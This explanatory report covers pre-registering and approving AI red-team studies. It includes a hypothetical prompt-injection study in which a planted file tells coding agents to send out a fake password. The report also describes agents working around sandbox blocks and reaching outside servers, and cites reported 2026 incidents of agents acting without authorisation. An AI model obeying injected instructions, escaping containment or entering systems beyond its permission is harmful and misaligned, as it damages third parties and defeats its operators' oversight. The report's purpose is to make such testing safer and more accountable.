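# Pre-registration and approval of AI red-team studies: authorisation, privacy, service terms, stop conditions and disclosure

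## What an AI red-team study is and what reviewers are asked to approve

An AI red-team study is a planned test in which people or programs attack an AI system, or direct an AI agent to attack a target, to find weaknesses. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Computer security professionals borrowed it for staged break-ins, and AI developers now use it for almost any deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. Because the test can itself do harm, a responsible team writes down beforehand what it will test, who has permitted the test, whose data and services it will affect, what will halt it and who will be told the findings. These documents form the approval packet, which reviewers (in a university, typically an ethics committee and the information security office) must accept before the study can start.

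### Attacking a model, and setting an agent to attack

Some studies attack a model's safeguards, the training and filters that should make it refuse harmful requests. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, describes such an exercise in four steps: assemble a team and set objectives, write attack prompts and enter them into the model, analyse which prompts produced harmful output, then act on the findings and perhaps publish them. In Ofcom's example, a social media platform is about to install a chatbot that children will probably use, and testers try to make it produce pornographic material. If they find that deliberately misspelt requests get past the filter, the platform can extend its list of prohibited prompts.

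A test like this produces text, images or sound, which can be harmful in themselves. Ofcom warns that the output can distress testers, and notes that possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so firms cannot test directly for it without risking prosecution. However, the output stays in the team's own files unless somebody passes it on.

Other studies measure how well an AI agent can hack. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Researchers give it a target, such as a practice server with a known flaw, and record whether it gets in. A mistake can affect people outside the study, because the agent's task is to get through barriers and only similar barriers separate the practice server from other people's systems. If the test network has an unnoticed connection to the internet, or the target's name happens to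 match a real company's, the agent may attack a real system as persistently as it would the practice one. Developers also tend to run these tests with safeguards reduced, since a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure, so fewer safeguards remain to stop an agent that attacks the wrong system.

### An invented study

The two kinds are harder to tell apart when the model under attack is an agent, as in this hypothetical study. A university team wants to know whether coding agents (agents that write and edit software) will follow an instruction in a file to leak a secret. The team creates files for a mock company and plants a fake password among them. It adds a hostile text file that looks like ordinary project notes but contains an instruction to send the password to an address the team controls. Then it gives the agent a routine programming job that involves reading the file,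 and watches whether the agent sends the password.

The team tests models from three companies. Each of these companies is a model provider, the term for whoever develops or serves the AI model under test. Every model faces the hostile file both with and without a defence meant to make the agent ignore such instructions, which gives six combinations. At 100 runs per combination the study comes to

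$$3 \times 2 \times 100 = 600 \text{ runs},$$

where a run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. The team carries them out 20 at a time on rented cloud machines.

Each run uses two pieces of software, a harness and a sandbox. The harness gives the agent its task and tools, and records and limits what it does. The sandbox is an isolated computing environment intended to contain the run's effects. Containment is not guaranteed, because the sandbox in this study cannot be wholly offline. The models run on their providers' computers, so every step an agent takes requires sending a message to one of three companies and receiving a reply.

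Reviewers should examine this study as they would a hacking test, even though its question makes it a safeguard test. The password is fake and the company does not exist, but the agents have a command line, 20 of them work at once, and each has read a file that urges it to send something out. Reviewers who saw only the words "fake password" might approve the study without looking closely at these conditions.

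### What the packet borrows

The practice of getting written permission and defining a scope comes from penetration testing, in which testers break into a client's computers at the client's request. Guessing passwords and copying files off someone else's server without the owner's consent is a crime in most countries, so the tester and client agree in writing on what the tester may and may not do, to which systems and when, and whom to call if something breaks. These terms are called the rules of engagement. The same practice can be used with AI agents, but an agent has only the instructions it is given, which it may misread or ignore, and it isn't accountable for breaking them as a human tester would be. A packet therefore also needs technical limits that hold even when the agent disregards the rules.

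Research ethics review adds questions about people and data. Universities require a committee to examine studies that involve human participants or information about identifiable individuals. A red-team study can affect people even if it recruits no participants. Ofcom's warning about distressing material implies that testers may be affected, and Ofcom lists effects on online users' privacy among the things it does not yet understand about red teaming. For the invented study, a reviewer would want to know whether the team wrote the mock company's files from scratch or adapted them from a real project, because adapted files may contain real names, e-mail addresses or even working passwords.

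The packet uses pre-registration, a practice from medicine and psychology in which a team makes a dated record of a study's questions, measures and analysis before it collects data. Its usual purpose is to stop researchers from choosing the most flattering measure after they have seen the results. In a red-team study, the record also lets reviewers see how much activity they are permitting, since approving 600 runs differs from approving as many as the team needs. AI researchers have begun to adopt the practice. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent the capabilities of AI models, had a protocol on the Open Science Framework, a public registry for research plans, and lists its departures from that protocol. It reports that the registration is dated earlier than the online preprint. Reviewers of a red-team study need a stricter order, with the record complete before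 the first run.

The remaining parts of the packet, on containment, halting, record-keeping and notice, owe most to the way security teams prepare for incidents. Put together, the parts and their questions are these:

| Part of the packet | Question for the reviewers |
|---|---|
| Pre-registration | What will the team measure, and how will it interpret the results, before it has seen any? |
| Authorisation and rules of engagement | Who has permitted the test, on which targets, by which methods and until when? |
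| Legal and service permissions | Do the law, the model providers' terms and the cloud host's terms allow what the team plans to do? |
| Privacy and ethics assessment | Whose data might the study touch, and whom might it hurt? |
| Sandbox configuration | What can the agent reach, and how does the team know that it can reach nothing else? |
| Stop conditions and restart rules | Which events halt a run or the whole study, and who decides that it may resume? |
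| Records and notification plan | What will the logs preserve, and whom will the team tell if an agent reaches an outsider's system? |
| Disclosure plan | Which companies will hear of a weakness before publication, and how long will they have to fix it? |

Reviewers learn more by comparing these documents than by checking each one separately. For example, if the invented study's rules of engagement forbid all internet access, but its sandbox configuration must let the agents contact three model providers, one of the documents is wrong. Reviewers should find that error before the study starts.

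No standard packet exists. The one described here combines several practices, and another institution could reasonably merge some parts or add others. In 2024 Ofcom named the lack of industry standards for red teaming as a difficulty, because evaluators could not tell what good work looked like. Parts of a standard have appeared since. María Victoria Carro and colleagues have written PREP-Eval, a protocol for pre-registering and reporting AI evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on how to report such evaluations, cites it as a manuscript under review. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still planning to adapt its core incident-response guidance to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Until there is a firmer standard, reviewers decide what a complete packet must contain, and their requirements will vary with how much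 they know.

### The US key practices of October 2026

Approval became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI developers began to disclose that their agents had acted without authorisation during training and evaluation. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made roughly 30 such disclosures between July and October. About half involved incidents that affected an outside party, such as the AI model host Hugging Face. One OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, and the government accepted all 18 recommendations from the review that followed, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

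The American response was *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence service, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The document contains ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. ExecutiveGov reports that outsiders gave feedback through a task group in a consortium that NIST convenes.

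US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", so an "SI agent" in the key practices is an AI agent. The change follows from The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, but the order's term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains. The order imposes no duty on private parties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), though it did start a 60-day process to draft a new legal definition for Congress.

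The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, though they say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. In a passage that The Vanguard USA quotes, CISA more specifically singled out cutting-edge agents "with reduced safeguards" that have not yet been deployed. A university team testing three companies' commercial models on a short programming job is at most a marginal part of that audience. The team would still benefit from reading the document, because its agents could escape by the same routes.

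Compliance is voluntary. The lawyers who summarised the document for the National Law Review note that the agencies expressly say they are not giving legal guidance, but predict that the practices will become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. These lawyers advise on such disputes, and although no court ruling supports their prediction yet, it is plausible enough that a team departing from a practice should record why. The document is mainly about incidents and does not prescribe an approval packet, but the agencies do want a structured risk assessment before an evaluation begins, and they want leadership to be satisfied with the risk before it goes ahead. One assessment can cover many runs, so the invented study would not need 600 assessments.

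The agencies' most useful material for a packet is their definitions of a control incident and a near-miss. A control incident (in full, "SI control incident") occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". The policies may be explicit or implicit, so an action can count even if the written instructions don't prohibit it. The incident may happen in development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but presents a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the university team discovered after 40 runs that its sandbox had an open route to the internet that no agent had used, that would probably be a near-miss.

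NIST, NSA and CISA compare the new term, "control incident", with NIST's older term, "cybersecurity incident". A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident has the AI system as its source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into a third party's server without being directed to, but an agent that made an unauthorised payment could cause a control incident without any hacking.

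The agencies' definition of a control incident covers only "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. A footnote adds that an action counts as instructed if the agent took it because of a prompt injection (text placed where the model will read it, and worded so that the model obeys it) or a hidden trigger that someone deliberately built into the model. The hostile file in the invented study is a prompt injection, so an agent that reads it and sends the fake password to the team's address has produced a data point but has not caused a control incident. The agent would have caused one if it had ignored the file, gone looking for other machines on the network and got past a block to reach them.

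A harder case lies between these. Suppose the file contains an instruction to send the password, the sandbox blocks the attempt, and the agent works around the block and delivers the password to a stranger's server. The injected instruction covered sending the password but not escaping the sandbox. On a literal reading of the footnote, the whole chain still results from an injection, so the agencies' term would not apply. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar calls this exclusion a blind spot, which is hard to dispute from the stranger's side because the intrusion is the same whatever caused it. In the agencies' defence, the exclusion distinguishes an agent's own departures from its task from attacks on the agent, which need different fixes, and a break-in at the stranger's server would still be a cybersecurity incident under the older definition. But for a study that works entirely by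 injection, the new definition is too narrow to be the only trigger for action. The team's packet has to treat any contact with an outside system that the rules of engagement do not permit as an event to act on, whoever or whatever prompted it.

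## Registering the questions, measures and analysis before testing

The pre-registration comes first in the packet because the other documents use its numbers. The most detailed guide to writing one for AI work is the protocol in *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. They adapted it from CRISP-DM, a late-1990s process for planning data-mining projects, and added a registration step.

### The six phases of PREP-Eval

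In phase 1 the team states why it is running the evaluation, then turns that purpose into a measurable objective. Carro and colleagues separate these steps because many evaluators decide what to measure without saying what the measurement is for. The purpose of the invented study might be to advise programmers on whether coding agents can safely read files from strangers. Its narrower technical objective would be to estimate how often each of three models sends out a fake password after reading one hostile file. Stating both makes it clear that a low rate on one file isn't enough to decide what to advise. In this phase the team also lists its resources, legal constraints and risks, with a fallback for each risk.

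Phase 2 covers the choice of method and the analysis. The team surveys existing methods, picks one and gives a better reason for the choice than popularity. Carro and colleagues want red-teaming to estimate risk, based on how probable and how damaging the flaws are, rather than simply find as many flaws as possible.

In phase 3 the team circulates a project plan for comment, then deposits everything written so far in a time-stamped repository. The registration may be public or private, and the team can leave out sensitive details such as members' names. In phase 4 the team collects data, usually after a small pilot. In phase 5 it runs the planned analysis, then checks the assumptions behind it and any odd results. In phase 6 the team files a final report alongside the original plan and explains each departure from it.

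Carro and colleagues accept any deviation that the team can explain clearly. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which reports studies of the software around a language model rather than red-team studies, set a stricter rule in its fourth registration. Any recorded deviation downgraded every claim to "descriptive only". One deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdicts for that study. This rule protects readers, but it also gives a team a reason not to record a small slip. A workable compromise for a red-team study is to treat changes according to when the team makes them. If the team records a change before the affected runs, those runs remain confirmatory. If it makes the change after seeing their results, the new analysis is exploratory.

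One worked example in *PREP-Eval* is a 2023 red-team exercise in which Stephen Casper and colleagues built a program to find prompts that made GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, state falsehoods. Casper's team never registered a plan, so Carro and colleagues reconstructed one from the published paper. The reconstructed plan has a target of more than 70% false statements, and the reported result was 74%, against 30% for ordinary prompts. Because the plan was written afterwards, it cannot show whether Casper's team chose that target before seeing the result.

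Carro and colleagues also point out that the team gave no measure of uncertainty for a result based on 100 prompts. If the prompts were independent, a 95% interval would run from about 65% to 82%, so the true rate could have been below the target. But they may not have been independent, since 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical when the researchers removed a reward for variety.

### What a red-team registration fixes

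Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the defence made no difference. Holm's correction raises the standard of evidence when a team runs several tests. The registration page for the invented study could read as follows.

| Item | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the defence lower the rate at which each model sends the fake password? |
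| Models and dates | Three models, by the exact version name each provider uses, with all settings and the first and last day of testing |
| Attacker's knowledge and budget | The attacker knows which models are under test but not the wording of the defence, plants one file per run and cannot revise it |
| Instructions | Full text of the programming job, the hostile file and the defence |
| Attempts | 100 runs in each of six combinations, 600 in all; up to 60 exploratory runs beforehand, reported separately |
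| Success | The password reaches the team's address, in plain text or in a reversible encoding |
| Judge | A script that searches everything arriving at that address; two people read 60 logs to check the script |
| Exclusions | Runs in which the provider's service fails before the agent opens the file; the team reports their number and does not replace them |
| Analysis | Success rate and 95% interval for each combination; Fisher's exact test of the defence for each model, with Holm's correction for three tests |
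| End of data collection | After 600 runs, whatever the results |

Each of these entries, even the most detailed, removes a choice that could change the result. A run in which the agent never opens the hostile file counts here as a failed attack. If the agent never opened the file in 10 of 100 runs and sent the password in 20, a team that dropped the 10 unopened runs afterwards could report a success rate of 22% instead of 20%.

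The definition of success leaves the most room for such choices. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. Most of the others took a definition from an earlier dataset or paper, or left it to the judging program.

Wan and colleagues then measured how much the choice of judge affects the results. They ran two attacks on two Llama models, using 520 harmful requests, and had eight automated judges score the same responses. For one of the attacks, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge and the model. One judge scored the attack as more than twice as successful on the older model as on the newer one (4.4% against 1.9%), though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Another judge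 scored it as less successful on the older model (3.5% against 7.7%). The first author's labels showed almost no difference (4.2% against 5.0%). Wan and colleagues acknowledge that one person's labels are a reference point rather than the truth. But because the responses were the same, only the judging can explain why the judges' results differed.

The cutoff for counting a response as a success also affects the measured success rate. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

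Human attackers produce the same ambiguity. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants made 82 attack attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures, 80% if they count as successes and 76% without them. Any of these choices could be defensible if the team makes it before counting.

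Success is easier to judge in the invented study, because it depends on whether a password arrives. An agent might still send only half of the password, or send it to a different address. Neither counts as a success under the entry above, but the second is an outside contact, which requires action under the packet.

### How instructions shape the findings

The registration should include the instructions given to testers, because the wording changes what they find. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues reviewed red-teaming practice and concluded that it lacked structure and standards. They also wrote a set of questions for teams to answer about their own designs.

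Two years later, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked at 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and still found wide variation. Some teams told testers to make the AI behave badly in any way they could, while others named a single risk. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some teams published their instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some reported an exercise without describing its instructions.

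Feffer and colleagues sorted the variation into 13 dimensions and tested a few of them in an experiment. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest level named only "physical harm", the middle level named loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making the poison ricin. That gave

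$$5 \times 3 \times 3 = 45$$

sets of instructions. An attacking model wrote 100 attack prompts from each set, and a standard program refined them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Response failures removed 1,688 of these (7.5%), leaving 20,812. A separate model scored each response out of 10, and 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
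|---|---|
| Detail of the named risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The averages obscure differences between types of harm. More detailed instructions lowered success for physical harm and harm to autonomy, and the most detailed instructions did best only for psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues estimate that the choice of risk shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for the choice of target model. The main patterns held when they used a leading commercial model as attacker or as target.

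The evidence is uneven across the four properties. The researchers assigned the risk and its level of detail, so those comparisons are experimental. Length, examples and definitions came with the original texts, and with only five originals, an apparent effect of examples could reflect some other feature of the texts that had them. One judge scored everything. But the case for disclosure doesn't depend on which property caused the differences, because two teams with different instructions can still get different rates from the same model. For the invented study, this means registering the programming job word for word, since even a stray sentence reminding the agent to protect secrets could lower the rate for reasons unrelated to the defence.

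### Counting attempts

A success rate also depends on how many attempts each target gets. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it fails with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 2\%$ and $k = 50$, this comes to 64%. Two teams could therefore test the same attack on the same model, and one could report that it works 2% of the time while the other reports that it breaks 64% of targets.

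Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this mistake to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. They argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and both measure it validly. A large sample does not make up for failing either condition. The first condition covers the attacker's resources, the requests tested, the criteria for success and how attempts are combined into a score, and the second covers the judge.

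The formula assumes that every target is equally vulnerable, which is rarely true. Suppose one request in ten succeeds 20% of the time and the other nine never succeed. The average is still 2% per attempt, but after 50 attempts only about 10% of the requests will have succeeded at least once, not the 64% calculated with the formula. The risk from a persistent attacker can therefore differ greatly even when the average is the same. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised a model's temperature (which controls how random its answers are) in a test of 100 harmful prompts, the average success rate per attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, while the chances of success for individual prompts became much more varied. The team should register which of the two figures it will report, and if it reports both, it should keep the results for each target.

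In the invented study the figure is the rate per run, and 100 runs leave considerable uncertainty. Wilson's method, which Wan and colleagues also used, gives a range for the true rate when $n$ runs produce an observed rate $\hat p$:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96 \text{ for a 95\% interval}.$$

For 20 successes in 100 runs, the range is 13.3% to 28.9%. If no agent sends the password in 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate a test with no leaks would occur by chance almost 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$). A test with no leaks in 100 runs therefore gives limited assurance to a company that will run the agent 10,000 times. To rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, the team would need 299 runs without a leak.

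These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the team set the temperature to zero and repeated an identical job, 100 runs might give little more information than one.

The choice of test can also change the conclusion. Suppose 20 of 100 agents send the password without the defence and 10 of 100 send it with the defence. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, while Fisher's exact test gives 0.073. A team that chose its test after seeing the counts could report either that the defence works or that it doesn't. The registered plan specifies Fisher's test and three comparisons, so the smallest of the three p-values must be below about 0.017. A drop from 20 to 10 would not meet that threshold, but a drop from 20 to 5 would.

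### When to stop collecting data

People who attack systems tend to stop once something works, and the habit inflates the reported rate. Take an attack that succeeds on 2% of attempts, and a tester who stops at the first success and reports one success over the number of attempts made. A lucky tester reports 100% or 50%, an unlucky one perhaps 0.5%, and the average report is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\ln\frac{1}{p}\approx 8\%,$$

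four times the true rate.

Checking for significance along the way causes a related problem. If the invented team finished its runs in five equal batches, tested the defence after each and stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, a useless defence would appear to work about 14% of the time instead of 5%. (This is the textbook figure for large samples.)

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs, as in the table. A team with good reason to look early, perhaps because runs are expensive, can register the looks in advance and use a stricter significance threshold, about 0.016 at each of five looks. A team can also stop once it reaches a chosen precision, and Carro and colleagues suggest registering an acceptable interval width. This rule is hard to exploit because the width is a poor guide to whether the defence works, but it can require many more runs. Estimating a rate near 20%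 to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 runs per combination, which would raise the total from 600 runs to 1,500.

A budget limit can also end data collection, and the plan can specify how. The registration for *What Does a Harness Repair?* had a ceiling of 700 yuan, at which the software paused the work, but only between runs. A halt for safety overrides any statistical stopping rule, and the team need only commit in the registration to reporting the runs completed before the halt.

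### Exploration and amendments

Many red-teamers would object that this misdescribes their work, because a good attacker follows leads, drops what fails and ends up somewhere no plan foresaw. The instruction study supports them. Feffer and colleagues first tried their attack prompts as written, found that they didn't work, and only then added the refining program. Had they fixed their plan before those trials, they would have been committed to an attack that didn't work. Carro and colleagues say their protocol is poorly suited to purely exploratory analysis. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about a neighbouring field, also acknowledges that fixing the type of model in advance can restrict researchers needlessly. It adds that registration cannot guarantee a valid measure, though it can help authors notice when they are drifting from what they meant to measure.

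The objection holds for discovery, but estimating a success rate needs different evidence. Suppose the invented team tests 20 wordings of the hostile file, 20 runs each, and every wording has a true success rate of 10%. There is a 59% chance that at least one wording will score 25% or more. Reporting that score as the wording's success rate would be misleading, because it is high only by chance. If the team tests the same wording in 100 fresh runs, the rate will probably fall back towards 10%.

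The team can explore as freely as its approval allows, then freeze the attack and measure it on new runs. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) studied how safety measures affect groups of AI agents in 16 languages. One of its four parts registered the plan after an exploratory stage and before a confirmatory one. The paper also states that the first part was exploratory and that its hypotheses were formed afterwards.

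An exploratory run can do as much damage as a confirmatory one, and perhaps more, since the attack is less familiar. The invented study's registration therefore caps exploratory runs separately, at 60, and reviewers would be approving 660 runs in total. If the team only wants to show that a leak is possible, exploration may be all it needs, because one well-documented success is enough. It should then present the finding as a demonstration rather than a rate.

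Dated amendments let researchers respond to surprises after they have frozen a plan. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested what happens when an attacker plants false text in documents that a language model consults about building rules. The researchers froze their hypotheses on 4 October 2026, before the first attack run. On 21 October, they added an amendment fixing the three cases for a further attack, before they had generated any false text for it. They made at least 16 amendments, which is a lot for a plan only weeks old, but readers can check the date of each one against the dates of the runs it affected.

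The most likely unplanned change in the invented study is that a provider replaces a model partway through. *Alignment Backfire* records two updates for model substitutions. The team could register in advance that it will stop testing the replaced model, report the completed runs under the old version name, and ask reviewers for up to 200 more runs if it wants to start again on the new version. A retest after a provider fixes a flaw would also need its own amendment.

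### Keeping the plan secret while proving its date

Public registration would spoil many attacks. If the hypothetical team posted its hostile file a month before testing, a provider could block that exact text, and anyone else could copy it.

One solution is an embargo. The team uploads the plan to a registry, which records the time and hides the contents until a chosen date. *What Does a Harness Repair?* registered its fourth study with the Open Science Framework on 3 November 2026, under an embargo until July 2027 that was to be lifted when the paper was posted.

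The other solution is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters from a file of any length. Changing a single comma in the file gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The team publishes the string first and the file later, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the file is unaltered. The hash should cover the attack materials and the judge's code as well as the plan. The poisoning study used a similar method, with hashes for the registration document and the files it names.

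A hash proves a date only if someone outside the team recorded it at the time. If a plan is a short form with a few blanks, an outsider could discover its contents by hashing every plausible version until one matched, so the team should add a line of random characters to the file before hashing it.

Neither method shows that a plan is the only one. A team could seal ten plans with different predictions and reveal only the one whose prediction came true. It could also seal a plan after starting the work. Carro and colleagues think that feedback deters people from registering finished studies, because a reviewer may ask for changes that are no longer possible. In the invented study, the reviewers would provide this check by reading the full plan in the approval packet. The registry would hold the plan's hash, and the model providers' usage records would show when the first run took place. The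 embargo should last at least as long as the providers need to fix whatever the team finds.

### How often teams register

Registered red-team studies exist, but they seem to be rare, and nobody appears to have counted them. Neither Wan's review of 76 papers nor Feffer's of 228 exercises recorded whether studies were registered. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a registration, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection. This is limited evidence about red-team studies, because benchmarks are standard tests and mostly not red-team studies. Much of the collection's other documentation was also missing, so the field may be empty only because nobody supplied links. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for a file format that would make such commitments checkable, puts adoption close to zero, but it relies on the same figure and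 its writer is promoting a product. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it pre-registers evaluations, which would not show up in a count of published papers.

Two attack studies from October and November 2026 show what registration adds. The poisoning study set a demanding test for its defence. With all three layers on, the attack's success rate had to fall to half its undefended level or to 10%, whichever was lower. The study's table of hypotheses marks that test as "not run" for one of the attacks. Without a registration, readers would probably never have learned that it was planned. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) registered each prediction before its run, along with the main measure and a rule for interpreting the result. It lists the outcomes beside the predictions, including checks that fell outside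 those rules.

*IatroBench* (2026) is a safety evaluation, not an attack study, and tests whether language models leave out medical information that people need. Its registered plan was to exclude pilot data and ignore empty answers, but 540 of the 785 scores in one set came from a pilot, and the study gave empty answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 4. The paper reports that under the registered rule, five of the six models meet the criterion for the first hypothesis, while GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08).

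## Who authorises the test and what the authorisation covers

The people responsible for the affected systems authorise a test by agreeing to it and setting its limits. A team needs this authorisation even if it has registered a plan, because registration only records what the team intends to do.

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) includes a template for penetration testers' rules of engagement. The template starts with the purpose, scope and risks of the test, then covers the people, dates, place, equipment, incident handling, target systems, permitted activities, data and reports. The leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management sign it to confirm that they understand the limits.

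The signatures matter because a penetration test consists largely of things the organisation's own policies prohibit, such as breaking into a server. The signatures also protect the testers, who can later show that management knew what the test would involve and agreed to it.

### A stage missing from AI papers

AI researchers have seldom described this step. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) drew on an earlier review of 69 papers about conventional red teams and 99 about AI red teams to compare which stages of a test each group mentioned. None of the 99 AI papers mentioned the first stage, pre-engagement, when the testers and their host agree on scope and rules.

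This doesn't prove that the AI teams lacked permission. A researcher who attacks a freely downloadable model on her own computer may have nobody else to ask, and papers often leave out paperwork. But at least one practical guide has the same omission. The plan template in AI Council Toolkit's *Red-Teaming* has spaces for the system under test, the objectives, the team, the methods, the findings and whatever is out of scope, but none for an approver, a time window or an emergency contact. The organisation's AI council receives the red team's report, but the template gives it no part in approving the plan.

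### The document line by line

For the invented study, the authorisation could read as follows.

| Line | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
| System owner | The head of the computing department, who is responsible for the cloud account and the mock company's files |
| Approver | The university's head of information security, or her deputy when she is away; either can refuse |
| Targets | Coding agents built on the three registered model versions, in sandboxes that the team creates for the study |
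| Exclusions | Everything else, and by name the university's network, its other cloud accounts and the cloud service that issues login keys to rented machines |
| Actions | As in the scope statement below |
| Accounts and credentials | One login for each team member and one temporary key for each run; the team cancels them all at the end |
| Time window | 11 to 29 January 2027, weekdays, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. |
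| Emergency contacts | Team leader, security duty officer, the cloud host's abuse desk and a security contact at each model provider |
| Expiry | The end of 29 January or the 660th run, whichever comes first |
| Changes that need fresh approval | A new model version, tool or outside address; a hostile file with a different aim; more runs; any weakening of the sandbox |

A system owner can give permission only for what she controls. If part of a network belongs to someone else, NIST advises usually getting that owner's written consent too. The head of the computing department therefore can't sign for the model providers or the cloud host. Their permission needs its own page in the packet.

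The approver needs to be free to refuse the study. NIST warns of a conflict of interest when the person who tests a system is also responsible for fixing the problems found. A team leader who approves her own study has a similar conflict, and so does an approver who reports to her. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a one-page guide for security managers, recommends recording the accountable person's job title as well as the name, so that a successor takes over the duty.

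NIST wants the exclusions listed by network address at least, and gives the example of a payroll database that is too important to risk. Such a list works when testers start from a known network. But an agent that finds a way onto the internet could reach millions of systems, too many to list, so the entry above excludes everything that isn't a target and then names the systems an agent would be most likely to come across.

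NIST says each tester should have a separate account so that the organisation can monitor it and close it afterwards. The same rule is useful for agents. If 20 agents shared one key, the team might be unable to tell which one had misused it.

NIST suggests testing live sites in the evening, when the test will disturb fewer people. The invented study should run during the day, because the mock company has no customers to disturb and the people who can stop an agent are at work then. The 660 runs, 20 at a time, make 33 batches. At three batches a day, they take 11 working days, which leaves four spare days in the window.

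The expiry date prevents an old approval from covering new work. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a framework for recording what security teams allow their AI agents to do, each grant of authority has an expiry date and a list of events that reopen the decision sooner. Before the approval expires, NIST allows testers to depart from the rules only with permission, normally in writing, from the original signatory or the person in charge. The invented team would need permission to give the agents a web browser, but not to correct a spelling mistake in its own notes.

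### When the tester is an agent

A human tester who isn't sure whether a server is in scope can call the named contact, but an agent will often decide for itself and continue. It might find a server's name in a file, conclude that the server belongs to the mock company and try to log in before anyone reads the log.

The agent's conclusion also depends on what people have told it. TechRadar reports that in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. An agent told this could treat any server it found as part of the exercise. Reviewers can guard against both the unintended connection and the incorrect description if the authorisation names the person responsible for the network connection and includes the exact instructions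 the agents will receive.

Clear instructions can't be relied on to keep an agent within its boundary. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies want operators to define each agent's intended boundary and to build their controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes. In the invented study, the team can't show the agents all the rules, because telling them "do not send data outside" would change the behaviour the team wants to measure.

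The people running a study need explicit rules. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from the AI Research Center, argues that testers should never have to guess whether they may use live services, submit personal information, create accounts or exceed normal usage limits. If they have to guess, a cautious tester may miss a serious flaw, a bold one may damage someone's system, and neither knows in advance whether the institution will defend the choice. The essay also argues that rules need not make testers predictable, because a team can fix the target, the authority and the safety limits while leaving testers free to try whatever they like within them.

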